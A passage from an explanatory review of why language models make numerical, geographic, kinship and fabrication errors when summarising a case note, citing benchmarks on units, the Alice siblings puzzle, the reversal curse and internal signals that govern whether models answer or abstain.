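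Such repairs were rare, covering between 0.18% and 5.05% of all questions depending on the model and task, and the intervention also made some correct answers wrong. On linear equations, it repaired 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points, so it must have made about 4.4% wrong. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and fell in four, and it never changed by more than 1.42 points.

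Digit bias therefore seems to cause a small share of numerical errors in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The origin of the bias is less certain. In their abstract, Shao and colleagues report "causal evidence" that a skew in the training data can carry over into a model's behaviour, but switching neurons off shows only that the neurons affect the output. In their limitations section, they say that they do not claim a causal link from the data to the bias, and that establishing one would require controlled changes to the training. Digit bias also does not explain the error in Mr Hale's dose, because 1.5 and 15 contain the same digits.

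### The same quantity in different notation

Losing a decimal point is an error of scale, and models also make such errors when they convert units. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when only the notation of a problem changes. A program generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers, then rewrote each in one to three ways, depending on the type of problem. It turned decimals into fractions or percentages, large numbers into scientific notation, digits into words, and units into smaller units, such as metres into centimetres. Five open-weight systems answered the resulting 8,600 prompts, four with reasoning off and GPT-OSS with reasoning set to low. Two of the systems were the same Qwen model, compressed to different degrees (Q4 and Q8).

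| System | Original wording | Converted units | Scientific notation, strict scoring | Scientific notation, audited scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Q4) | 99.5% | 99.7% | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Q8) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 97.1% | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 69.9% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Mistral Small 4 had trouble with converted units, though it answered 98.0% of the same 1,000 problems correctly in their original units. One problem it got wrong was to find the total length in metres of 11 boards cut by a carpenter, each 330 centimetres long. The correct answer is 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, or 36.3 metres.

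Mistral multiplied correctly and got 3,630 centimetres, but its final answer for the total length of the boards was 3,630 metres. It kept the figure and changed the unit, as the summary of Mr Hale's note did when it turned 12 km into 12 miles.

Of Mistral's 301 errors on converted units, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. Atta-Duncan notes that this would happen if the model kept the number of smaller units but labelled it with the larger unit, though the output alone cannot confirm it.

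The result may not generalise far. The other four systems handled the conversions well, and 253 of the 265 errors came from two of the benchmark's six templates. Mistral also tended to answer with almost no working. Its median reply to these problems was 11 tokens, compared with 53 for GPT-OSS and at least 168 for the Qwen systems.

In the scientific-notation columns, by contrast, strict scoring counted correct answers as failures because of how they were written. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit but did not say how to write the number. The scoring program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, the form most people learn at school. Atta-Duncan then used a fixed set of rules to rewrite the rejected answers in the accepted form and ran the same program again. Mistral's score rose from 0.5% to 99.6%. Most of the Qwen systems' remaining errors came from replies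 that reached the length limit.

Someone who saw only the strict scores would conclude that these models cannot use scientific notation. The audit did not change the result for the carpenter's boards, because "3630 meters" was already in the accepted format.

Notation had some effect. When fractions replaced decimals, the Qwen models lost 6 to 8 percentage points and Mistral lost 9, while GPT-OSS lost nothing. Writing numbers as words, such as "twelve" for 12, changed hardly anything. These differences are consistent with the view that models respond to the form of a number as well as its value. They do not show that tokenization is the cause, because Atta-Duncan did not vary the tokenizers.

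### Distances, directions and travel times

To state the distance between two real places, a model needs information about where they are. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models contain something like a map. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* summarises their work as showing that a simple linear formula could recover spatial quantities, such as latitude and longitude, from a model's internal state. The finding makes it hard to argue that models represent places only as words that tend to occur together, but it does not show that the map is detailed or that models use it when they answer.

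The models' map of the world seems to be coarse. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models without tools. Given a pair of coordinates, the models named the right country 59% to 97% of the time, but the right city at most 23% of the time. Given a city's name and either its latitude or its longitude, they supplied the other to within a tenth of a degree (at most 11 km) in 8.3% of cases on average. Accuracy also varied by region, with models naming the right city for 14.7% of locations in North America and 2.6% in South Asia.

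When the question supplied the coordinates and the model only had to calculate the distance, GPT-5.1's average error was about 0.1%, although other models did far worse. So a model may be able to compute distances almost perfectly and still misstate the distance between two towns because it has the wrong location for one of them.

A model can fill such a gap with a generalisation when answering questions about direction. When asked which direction Toronto is from Portland, Oregon, models placed Toronto to the north, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is farther north, at a latitude of 45.5 degrees compared with Toronto's 43.7. Truong and colleagues found that adding the coordinates to the question corrected this error, but the test had only 22 questions and the gain was five questions. On some other kinds of directional question, models got no answers right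 with or without coordinates.

The newest models do badly at street-level geography. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on addresses, routes and nearby businesses in West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Without tools, overall scores ranged from 0.5% to 12.0%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%, and 4.3% with more reasoning, because reasoning cannot recover a street layout that the model never learned. With map tools, the same model scored 99.3%.

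The scoring was strict: an answer about a route had to be within 1% of the true road distance, or 30 metres on a 3 km trip, so "about 3.1 km" would have failed. Some of the wrong answers may have been good enough for planning a visit. Strict scoring is less of an explanation for the errors on compass directions, where the models chose from eight options. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 40% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. These figures are rough because there were ten questions of each kind, all about one city.

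Models sometimes don't use the coordinates they are given. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) placed questions about direction and distance in conversations about hotels and restaurants, and supplied the coordinates. Qwen3 4B reasoned that since two venues were both in the east of town, neither could be south of the other. Mistral Small 24B put a guest house and a restaurant about 1.5 miles apart, "about a 30-minute walk", without any calculation. The two figures are consistent with a walking speed of three miles an hour, which makes the answer look calculated.

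A stated distance can make a model less accurate. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) tested how well models locate places in New Zealand from descriptions such as "30 miles S of Auckland City". GPT-4o was more accurate after the researchers deleted the distance. The same deletion made a Mistral model trained for the task slightly less accurate, as one would expect if it was using the number.

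Nobody appears to have measured how often models swap miles for kilometres, or give the straight-line distance when the user wants the distance by road. Both mistakes would be recognisable in a large set of answers. Swapping the units makes an answer too large or too small by a factor of 1.609. Measuring in a straight line makes nearly every answer too short, especially where a river or a railway forces a detour. Choudhary and colleagues scored road distances but did not sort the wrong answers by these mistakes, so the 12 miles in Mr Hale's summary illustrates a possible error whose frequency is unknown.

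### Calculation slips and hallucinations

Much of this arguably has little to do with hallucination. A person who forgets to divide by 100 has made a slip, and it would be odd to say that she had imagined something. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) offers evidence for this view. In October 2025, the researchers gave five chatbots 500 everyday calculation problems on subjects such as finance, health and physics. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then classified the wrong answers.

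| Type of error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Precision or rounding | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong method or formula | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong parameters | 4.7% |
| Incomplete answer | 1.3% |
| Refusal | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% |

The scores imply about 1,140 wrong answers, so 0.1% of them is one case. Herambourg and colleagues conclude that numerical reasoning is "a distinct failure mode", separate from the errors models make in open-ended writing.

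The benchmark supports that conclusion less firmly than the table suggests. Herambourg and colleagues point out that most of its problems supply the figures and have one correct answer, which leaves a model little to invent. They also count only invented data, constants or references as hallucination. Under a wider definition, some of the other rows would count too. For example, one problem asked for the adult weight of a 3 kg puppy aged six weeks. DeepSeek assumed that such a puppy has reached a quarter of its adult weight and gave 26 pounds, while the reference answer was 57. Herambourg and colleagues classify this as a wrong assumption, but the assumption is also a claim about puppies that they treat as false.

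The low accuracy should also be discounted somewhat. Most of the paper's authors work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers, and an answer had to match the calculator's rounding. For a woman of 5 feet 3 inches who weighs 180 pounds, Gemini gave a body mass index of 31.8 and the calculator gave 31.9, a difference too small to mislead anyone. Other errors were large. In a lottery problem, ChatGPT-5 put the number of ways to draw 6 balls from 76 at 2,265,690,666, about ten times the correct 218,618,940.

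Whatever the cause, the reader sees a plausible false statement and no sign of an error. That makes the answer a hallucination in the broad sense, and also under the narrower definition that Kim and colleagues prefer, which requires a confident error. A social worker who reads that Mr Hale's round trip is 26 km cannot tell whether the model doubled 12 wrongly or miscopied it as 13 and doubled that correctly. The difference matters for preventing further errors, because a calculator would help only in the first case.

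## Third explanation: models do not keep family relations and sex consistent

A calculator would not fix the faulty summary's mistake about Ruth, who is Mr Hale's sister, not his sister-in-law. The third explanation is that a model learns how sentences about families usually go, but doesn't build from them a single picture of who the people are and how they are related that every later sentence has to fit. A person reading the case note pictures a man and his sister, and would notice at once that "In March she fell" describes the wrong person. A model that works mainly from the wording can state a relation correctly in one sentence and contradict it in the next.

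### What a kinship answer requires

If Ruth has a son, Tom, then Mr Hale is Tom's uncle. The table shows how a model could go wrong when asked how Mr Hale is related to Tom or, more simply, how Ruth is related to Mr Hale.

| What the answer must get right | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mr Hale is Tom's uncle | Tom is Mr Hale's uncle |
| Generation | Mr Hale is Tom's uncle | Mr Hale is Tom's great-uncle |
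| Blood or marriage | Ruth is Mr Hale's sister | Ruth is his sister-in-law |
| Sex of the person named | Mr Hale is Tom's uncle | Mr Hale is Tom's aunt |
| Point of view | Mr Hale is Tom's uncle | "Brother", which is what he is to Ruth |

Keeping family relations consistent can depend on knowing a person's sex. "Ruth is Daniel's sister" implies that Daniel is Ruth's brother only because Daniel is a man. If the note had said "Sam's sister Ruth", Sam could be Ruth's brother or sister, and a model would need Sam's sex from somewhere else.

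*SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 6,000 Chinese and English multiple-choice questions generated by a program from a set of facts and rules. The models did worse on family relations than on general social ones, such as who is whose colleague. Their errors clustered on in-law terms and on generational terms that also depend on sex, relative age, or the mother's or father's side. They also sometimes reversed a relation, treating "A is B's mentor" as "A is B's apprentice".

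People also find such questions hard. Eight Peking University students, allowed pen and paper, answered 98.6% of the easy social questions correctly but only 44.6% of the hard ones, which concerned Chinese family networks. They averaged 70.8% across all their Chinese social questions, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.8% on a larger set. A mistake about a distant cousin by marriage is therefore weak evidence that models lack something people have, and mistakes on short problems that almost any adult can solve are more informative.

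### Alice's brothers and sisters

In the best-known problem of this kind, a girl called Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 7, Alice and her six sisters. In general, if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, her brother has *M* + 1 sisters, whatever *N* is. The tempting answer is *M*, which leaves out Alice.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, put the puzzle to language models in four variations.

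| Variation | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer | Answer that leaves out Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The journal version of the study is Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They tested each model on every variation at least 30 times with each of several instructions. One instruction was to give only the number, and another was to think carefully first. GPT-4o did best, averaging 58.9% correct answers, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 50.7% and GPT-4 with 48.0%. Most of the others stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

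The averages combine very different results across variations. GPT-4 was right almost every time on variation 4 and almost never on variation 3, whichever instruction it received. Where a model did badly, its most frequent answer was wrong, so taking the majority answer over repeated attempts would not have helped. The wrong answers often came with confident, plausible-sounding explanations.

To find out which step failed, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (*N*), how many siblings Alice has (*N* + *M*), and how many girls there are (*M* + 1). The swings mostly disappeared, even for models that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle.

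The question about girls is the most revealing of these controls because it has the same answer as the puzzle. A model that answers it correctly has inferred from "she" that Alice is a girl and added one to the number of sisters. The puzzle adds only the switch from Alice's sisters to her brother's. The result counts against the idea that these models missed Alice's sex or could not add. It fits the narrower idea that they failed to combine the facts when counting the brother's sisters.

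Accuracy varied just as much in a version of the problem about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore describe kinship errors as one case of a broader failure to recognise the same structure in different instances of a problem.

### Objections to the puzzle

Ambiguous wording cannot explain why GPT-4 nearly always solved one variation and nearly always failed another, because all four variations contain the same ambiguity. If Alice and her brother share only one parent, he may have sisters who are not hers. The study assumes that all the siblings share both parents. The version about friends includes a sentence that removes the ambiguity, and the swings remained.

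A stronger objection to the wording is that the variations differ in more than their numbers, which are supposed to be the only difference. As printed in the preprint, variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while variations 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. GPT-4's best and worst cases also differ in this order, so the order may account for part of the effect. That would still be a fault in the model, since the order doesn't change the family, but a different fault from sensitivity to numbers.

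Another difficulty is that a published puzzle can leak into the training data of later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved the original almost every time. It also handled a version with Bob in place of Alice. But its accuracy collapsed on a closely similar, unpublished version with both Alice and Bob.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude had been trained on the original puzzle. To test whether this could produce such a pattern of scores, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B further on examples generated from the Alice puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most of the original variations, but it still did badly on the version with two named siblings. Training on the puzzle could therefore explain Claude's scores, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. In either case, success on the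 original puzzle is now weak evidence of a new model's ability.

Reasoning models do better, but some still fail. To limit the effect of leakage, the journal version of the paper tested them on the question about friends and two harder problems instead of the original. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58.8% of the questions about friends and o1-mini 52.9%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers solved 0.3%, although it scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of advanced school problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% over the three problems, and their scores varied only slightly, but the study could not rule out leakage for them.

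All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures show a weakness in earlier systems but don't cover current ones. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems lack variety. They changed "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in the preprint's title to the more cautious "generalization deficits" in the journal version. Even in the preprint, they reported that the larger models sometimes reasoned correctly.

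### Familiar words and made-up words

More recent models show a milder form of the same sensitivity. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) generated 500 small family networks and wrote two versions of each, one in ordinary English and one with invented words. In one example, Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, and Julia is female. The question is what Julia is to Eric, and the correct answer in both versions is "aunt". The second version defines "nuk" as "is a parent of" and "wug" as "is a sibling of", then uses these words to give the same facts.

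If a model turned each text into a set of people and links and then worked only with the links, the vocabulary should not matter once the model had read the definitions. Pashby compared four models, with any separate reasoning step turned off and answers limited to one line.

| Model | Ordinary words | Made-up words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 |
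| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 |

In one family, Adam and Kevin are married, and Iris is Kevin's parent. Asked in ordinary words what Adam is to Iris, all four models answered "son-in-law". With the made-up words, three answered "husband" and one "brother-in-law". Those three models correctly gave Adam's relation to Kevin, but the question asked for his relation to Iris. A model makes a similar mistake when it gives the number of sisters Alice has instead of the number her brother has.

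Two of the rows need qualifying. The smaller Qwen model often gave answers that were not on the accepted list, such as "grandchild" where the scoring required "grandson" or "granddaughter". Among its answers that were on the list, 82.0% were right with ordinary words and 57.3% with made-up ones. Much of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from the 66 families involving great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be chance.

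The gap is also easy to reduce. With up to 512 tokens for reasoning, the three models other than Qwen3.8-Max did about equally well on both versions. Gemma 4 31B scored 99.6% with ordinary words and 99.8% with made-up ones. A limit of 32 tokens, however, made all four models worse on the made-up words, perhaps because it cut off their reasoning. In a follow-up that added irrelevant relatives to the families, giving Gemma 4 31B a list of the permitted answers cut its gap from 35.6 points to 4.0.

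Pashby therefore concludes that these models' success depends on how a problem is presented, but leaves open what happens inside them. A model might combine family links correctly and fail only to work out what "nuk" means. The versions with made-up words were also longer and could list the facts in a different order. Case notes don't use invented words, so the results for ordinary English are more relevant to everyday use. There, three of the four models got at least 96.8% of the short, clearly stated family problems right without any reasoning step.

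### Family trees and relative positions

Comparing a model's answers with one another can also expose errors. If it puts A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, at least one answer must be wrong, whatever their true positions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, used such loops to measure contradiction. They asked a model to compare every pair in a set, such as 20 historical figures by date of birth, and then estimated how many answers would have to change for them all to fit one order.

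Their family test had 11 people in four generations, identified by letters, and ten facts that determine everyone's sex and all the relations. E is F's husband, C is E's son, and A is F's daughter. The test treats E and F as the parents of both C and A. C has a son, Z, and A has a daughter, X, so E is the grandfather of both. DeepSeek-R1 called him Z's great-grandfather and X's grandmother.

Both answers are wrong. The first adds a generation, and the second changes E's sex, although the prompt had called him a husband. No family could satisfy both answers, as the third explanation predicts if the model worked out each relation separately.

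Most of the mistakes that Lin and colleagues found in the family test involved in-laws or a person's sex. The rates differed widely:

| Model | Wrong answers about the family |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (16B) | 84.3% |

These figures, which the study labels "inconsistency", are error rates, because the ten facts determine every answer. A model could be wrong about a whole branch of the family without contradicting itself. The test used only one family. The percentages are consistent with about 102 scored answers, which would mean two mistakes for o4-mini and 14 for GPT-4o.

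Map positions allow the same kind of test, because "A is north-east of B" is also a relational fact. Lin and colleagues invented a map of 20 places and described it in several ways. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates of every place. When the prompt gave each place's position relative to one central place, the model's error score was 4.7% for east and west and 3.7% for north and south. The scores rose to 72.7% and 72.2% when the prompt gave only the step from each place to the next, as in "five units east and two units north".

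The last description contains as much information as the coordinates, but the model has to add up the steps, just as it has to combine "son of" and "husband of" to work out a family relation. Reasoning models did much better at this. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 26% on both axes, and o4-mini scored 0% and 3.2%. They were also better at noticing contradictory steps. Given 380 contradictory cases and the option of pointing out the contradiction, o4-mini did so in 99% and GPT-4o in 15%. A social worker's file may well contain two incompatible accounts of a family, and a model like GPT-4o would usually pick an answer without mentioning the conflict.

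Some of these errors were reversals. When asked how A relates to B, a model sometimes worked out how B relates to A, then swapped the names without changing the relation. In a family, this would turn an uncle into a nephew. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error at an earlier stage, when a model converts a story into a diagram of people and links. The paper's method follows every path between the two people, so that one reversed link doesn't make all the possible answers wrong.

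Lin and colleagues also tried teaching small models the underlying facts, such as the latitude and longitude of each US state. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the states rose by 25 points to 61%, but its comparisons between states became 13 points more contradictory. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 69 points to 96%, but its comparisons were no more consistent than before. Both models could repeat the facts they had learned but did not reliably use them to answer questions about relations.

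### The reversal curse

The same separation appears when a model learns a fact in one direction and has to recall it in the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure *the reversal curse* in 2023. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not name Pfeiffer's son. Across many celebrities, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the child 33% of the time.

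This may be because models learn by predicting the next token. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce her name after his, but not his name after hers. The first order is far more common because text about celebrities usually starts with the celebrity. To rule out other differences between famous children and their parents, Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts in only one order, and the models failed when asked in the other.

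The reversal curse affects facts a model learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that a model could reverse a fact when the fact was in the prompt. The curse is therefore a good explanation for missing relatives in answers to closed-book questions, but a poor one for the summary of Mr Hale's note, because the model had the words "his sister Ruth" in its prompt.

Kinship also makes reversal harder to test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid reversal. For example, "Ruth is Daniel's sister" does not imply that Daniel is Ruth's sister. A model that always swapped the names would make a different error, so a fair test has to specify the correct inverse of each relation.

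In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute some researchers' view that the reversal curse is a built-in limit of models that predict text from left to right. In their example, a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and must then say who Bob's wife is. A model with a billion parameters almost never managed such reversals after training on the forward facts alone, but succeeded half the time with a changed mix of training data. They also prove that a very small, single-layer model can learn to reverse facts from such data.

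A model that gets the reverse answer right may have stored the link between two people twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, which is known to help with reversal. This training worked only if it made the models predict the first-named person as well as the second. The researchers found little sign inside the models of a single record that served both directions. Their measurements fitted two separate entries, one for "Alice's husband is Bob" and one for "Bob's wife is Alice".

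This evidence is probably the most direct support for the third explanation, because it covers how models store relations as well as what they answer. If a model stores a relation as two entries, the entries may disagree. The evidence is still indirect, and it comes from models trained for the experiment, so it may not apply to commercial assistants.

### Kinship terms that English lacks

English leaves out kinship distinctions that other languages require. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*, while English calls both "uncle". In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested whether models use such words correctly in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. They asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to relatives, running each prompt three times. Some prompts gave only a general English term, such as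 "my uncle", while others spelled out the relation, such as "my father's elder brother".

When the prompt spelled out the relation, the best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72.3% of its messages. The figure was 48.7% for Kimi-K2.6, 40.5% for Sarvam-M, 35.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 24.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. In-laws were again among the hardest relatives. Together, the five models got the term right 4.4% of the time for a husband's sister's husband and 6.7% for a younger sister's husband, but 58.3% for an elder brother's wife.

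Two of the models did far better when they only had to choose the term from four options. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term in 90.7% of cases but wrote it in 36.0% of the matching messages. Pardasani and Singh stop short of concluding that the model knew the word but failed to use it, because the wrong options were not closely related to the right one and choosing a letter requires no spelling.

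Some of the failures had nothing to do with family relations. The scoring program searched each message for a listed word in the native script, and Llama-3.3-70B answered all 162 of the fully specified Korean requests in Latin letters. Without those requests, its score rises from 24.2% to about 37%. But in 52% of the five models' failed replies to fully specified prompts, the program found a different kinship term from its list, which suggests that many of these replies did confuse one relative with another. The program could not confirm this, because the other term might refer to someone else mentioned in the message.

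In Hindi, the models tended to mistake the mother's relatives for the father's. For five matched pairs, such as the father's mother and the mother's mother, they were 43 points more accurate on the father's relatives. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 90 points and addressed a maternal grandmother as *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother. GLM-5.1's gap was only 3 points. In Korean the average gap was 4 points, and for two of the pairs the models were more accurate on the mother's relatives. The Hindi gap is much larger than the average gap of 9 points in Tamil, which could be due to chance because four of the five Tamil pairs use the same word for both sides of the family.

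Those prompts specified a maternal grandmother, so *dadiji*, which means paternal grandmother, was wrong. Other prompts referred only to "my grandmother", so a model writing in Hindi had to ask which side of the family she was on, offer both words or guess.

### Sex that the text leaves out

English creates the same difficulty with "he" and "she". If a case note says "The nurse will call on Monday" and a summary refers to the nurse as "he" or "she", the summary states the nurse's sex, which the note does not give. The problem is more common in translation. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both sexes, so "O bir hemşire" can mean "He is a nurse" or "She is a nurse". A model translating it into English has to choose, unless it uses "they" or repeats the noun.

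When a text doesn't state a person's sex, a model can assume whichever sex is more common in similar text. Names are an unreliable clue, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Occupations are a worse one, because they only indicate what proportion of the people in a job are men or women. Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun tested four chatbots in 2023 with sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The chatbots were three to six times more likely to pick the person whose job matched the stereotype for that sex. They usually didn't mention that the sentence was ambiguous, although they could recognise the ambiguity when asked directly. Those chatbots are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how large the problem is today.

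Models make two kinds of error about a person's sex. When DeepSeek-R1 called E a grandmother, the prompt had already established that E was male. This is a *wrong category*, and a checker can find it by comparing the answer with the source. When a translation makes a nurse a woman although the Turkish text leaves the nurse's sex open, it follows a *biased default*. The nurse may be a woman, but the source neither supports nor contradicts this. Such a bias shows only across many texts that leave the sex open, if a model nearly always fills it in the same way.

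A default can even score best on the usual measure, accuracy. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a set of texts are women. A model that always writes "she" will be wrong about 10% of the nurses. A model that writes "she" 90% of the time, at random, will be wrong about 18%, because it errs on a tenth of the women and nine-tenths of the men. Scoring by accuracy therefore favours the fixed default, as it favours guessing in the first explanation, but every error is then about a man. A model that used "they" or "the nurse" would make none of these errors but would earn no credit on a test that accepted only "he" or "she".

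The two errors can also combine when a default is strong enough to override the text. GPT-OSS-120B's *dadiji* looks like an example, although the default there concerns the side of the family rather than sex. A similar error in English would be using "she" in a summary for a midwife who is named in the note as Mr Clarke.

The pronoun used for Mr Hale in the sentence about his fall is also a wrong category, because the note says "he". Stereotype is an unlikely cause, because nothing about falling in a kitchen at 71 outweighs the "Mr" in the first sentence. The more likely influence is Ruth's name, which comes just before the pronoun in the text the model is continuing. Repeating "Mr Hale" in that sentence would have avoided the need for a pronoun.

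## Fourth explanation: models fail to recognise what they do not know, and invent records

The 2019 scan is the one line of Mr Hale's summary that the first three explanations barely account for. The note doesn't mention a scan that the model could have miscopied or attached to the wrong person, so we still need to explain why the model didn't leave it out. According to the fourth explanation, a model has internal signals that reflect whether it knows about a subject, and these help determine whether it answers or declines. If the signals indicate knowledge the model lacks, or indicate ignorance too weakly, the model answers anyway and makes up the content.

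### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model fill in facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

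They then examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each name. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. These patterns, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can describe. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones.

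The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The team also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these.

A feature can accompany ignorance without affecting what the model does, so Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features directly. This technique, called *steering*, adds a multiple α of the feature's direction *d* to the internal state *x*:

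*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters, and made three changes:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question.
- Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often.
- Altering the weights so that no part of the model could produce the "unknown" feature made it decline far less often.

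The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even a famous one.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, and the same features influenced whether the chat model declined. They take this as evidence that later training repurposed an existing recognition signal.

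The effects needed a push about twice the size of the internal state, and they were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, works somewhat differently. Its features for "can't answer" activate whenever the text is laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, whatever the user asks. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The model answers only when features for familiar names and known answers suppress this default.

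When completing plain text, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a guess, since it has no information about Batkin. When a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, its reply is an apology that it can find no record of him. The name Michael Jordan suppresses this default response, so the model answers the question.

Researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the features for known answers, the model assigned Batkin a sport apparently at random, and in some runs it chose chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most effects needed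 changes far stronger than the model's normal activity.

This explanation does help explain one error that nobody induced. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

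Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, but recognising a name doesn't mean knowing what the person has published. On this account, the riskiest subjects are people and topics that appear in the training data often enough for a model to recognise them but not often enough for it to describe them. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a single case, and establishing it would take many more.

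### Answering when no answer exists

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. In the first set, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer. In the second, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In the third, every question needs several documents, and the unanswerable ones lack one of them.

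Before a model writes its first word, it has already given every token a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin an abstention, such as those that open "Unsure" or "Don't know", and defined a margin:

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign matched what the model then wrote. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions in every model, so the models contain some information about which questions they cannot answer. But it was still positive for 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

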